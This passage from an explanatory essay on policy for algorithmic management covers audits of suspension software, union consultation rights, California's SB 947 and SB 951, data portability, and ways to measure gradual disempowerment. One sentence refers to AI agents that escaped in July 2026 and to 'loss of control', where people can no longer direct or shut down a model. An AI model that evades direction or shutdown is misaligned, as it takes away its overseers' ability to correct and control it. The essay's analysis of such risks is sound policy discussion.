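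The company should also plant some justified suspensions, to expose reviewers who reversed everything. It should run the test at normal speed, without telling the reviewers which cases were false, and repeat it whenever the software changed. The results would be more believable if an outside body chose the cases.

Small organisations might find this too expensive. A town with one benefits officer can't easily run a trial with hundreds of cases, although several towns that used the same software could share one. Somebody would also have to choose the pass mark. A legislature can't determine by experiment how many wrongful suspensions are acceptable, and the people who might lose their income should have some influence over the decision.

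### Bargaining and leaving

Workers can gain that influence by bargaining as a group. Through a union, couriers can argue about the rule behind a suspension, rather than each arguing about her own. The Platform Work Directive requires companies to consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change their monitoring and decision software. A company with more than 250 workers in the country must also pay the reasonable costs of an expert to advise the representatives.

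Consultation doesn't give workers a veto. German works councils have a stronger right, since an employer generally needs their agreement before it introduces technology to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that said studios couldn't require them to use AI to write.

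California has moved a little in this direction. Drivers for some gig companies have had the right to organise and bargain through representatives since January 2026, according to Satenberg's *California Legislative Update For Employers*. SB 947 also lets a union waive the Act's protections if its agreement with the employer protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. This could produce rules that suit a particular workplace better than the Act's, but a weak union might give up more protection than it gains.

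If AI keeps making workers easier to replace, unions may find it easier to win a say over software now than in ten years.

People who can't change a system may still be able to leave it. The directive helps platform workers a little by letting them take their data with them, including their ratings. After five years of good reviews, the courier in Turin could have her ratings sent directly to a competitor at no charge. But the competitor doesn't have to take them into account, and if it uses similar software, the same phone might get her suspended there too.

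A right to leave a service is most useful when people have an alternative. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology companies to make it easier for users to move their data and switch services. But this doesn't help someone whose office does everything in Google Docs unless the rest of the office moves too. People can't take a housing benefit claim to another government, so for public services, the right to have a human decide and the right to vote matter more than the right to leave.

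### Influence across a whole society

Even if all these rules worked perfectly, people could still lose influence over society. A company could give every suspended courier a fair hearing and then replace all its couriers with delivery robots. This would not break Article 22, Article 14 or the directive, which protect people who are part of a system but don't require anyone to keep them in it.

A few laws cover more than individual cases. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms and search engines assess their effects on elections and public debate. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks to "society as a whole". An accompanying code of practice names loss of control as one such risk, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. This definition fits the escaped agents of July 2026 better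 than it fits gradual disempowerment, where every model might do as its owner asked.

Lawmakers could at least find out whether people are losing control. Kulveit and colleagues have proposed indicators such as labour's share of income and how much money AI systems spend without supervision, but firms don't have to publish most of this information. California will collect a small part of it under SB 951. From January 2027, a company that must give notice of a mass layoff will have to state whether automation is wholly or substantially the cause. It must also report how many people are losing their jobs, in which occupations, and what kind of technology is replacing them. The state will publish summaries.

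These notices will miss much of AI's effect on jobs, because a firm that stops hiring junior staff doesn't lay anyone off, and a firm that fears bad publicity may blame a weak market. In November 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a bill that would make large companies report regularly on jobs they cut because of AI. The Platform Work Directive will also produce useful figures, since platforms must tell the authorities how many people work for them and, on request, those workers' average hours and income.

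The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure political influence by comparing 1,779 American policy proposals from 1981 to 2002 with opinion polls from the time. They found that once they allowed for what the rich and organised interest groups wanted, the views of average citizens made almost no difference to what the government did. Critics reply that average and rich Americans usually want the same things, so average citizens often get the policies they want, even if their views aren't the reason.

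Researchers could repeat this comparison every few years and track how much work and government AI has taken over. If policy followed public opinion less closely as automation increased, and the decline was largest in the places that automated most, that would be a sign of the loss Kulveit and colleagues fear. But if Gilens and Page are right, average Americans had little influence to lose even before AI, so a study that began only now might find no decline.
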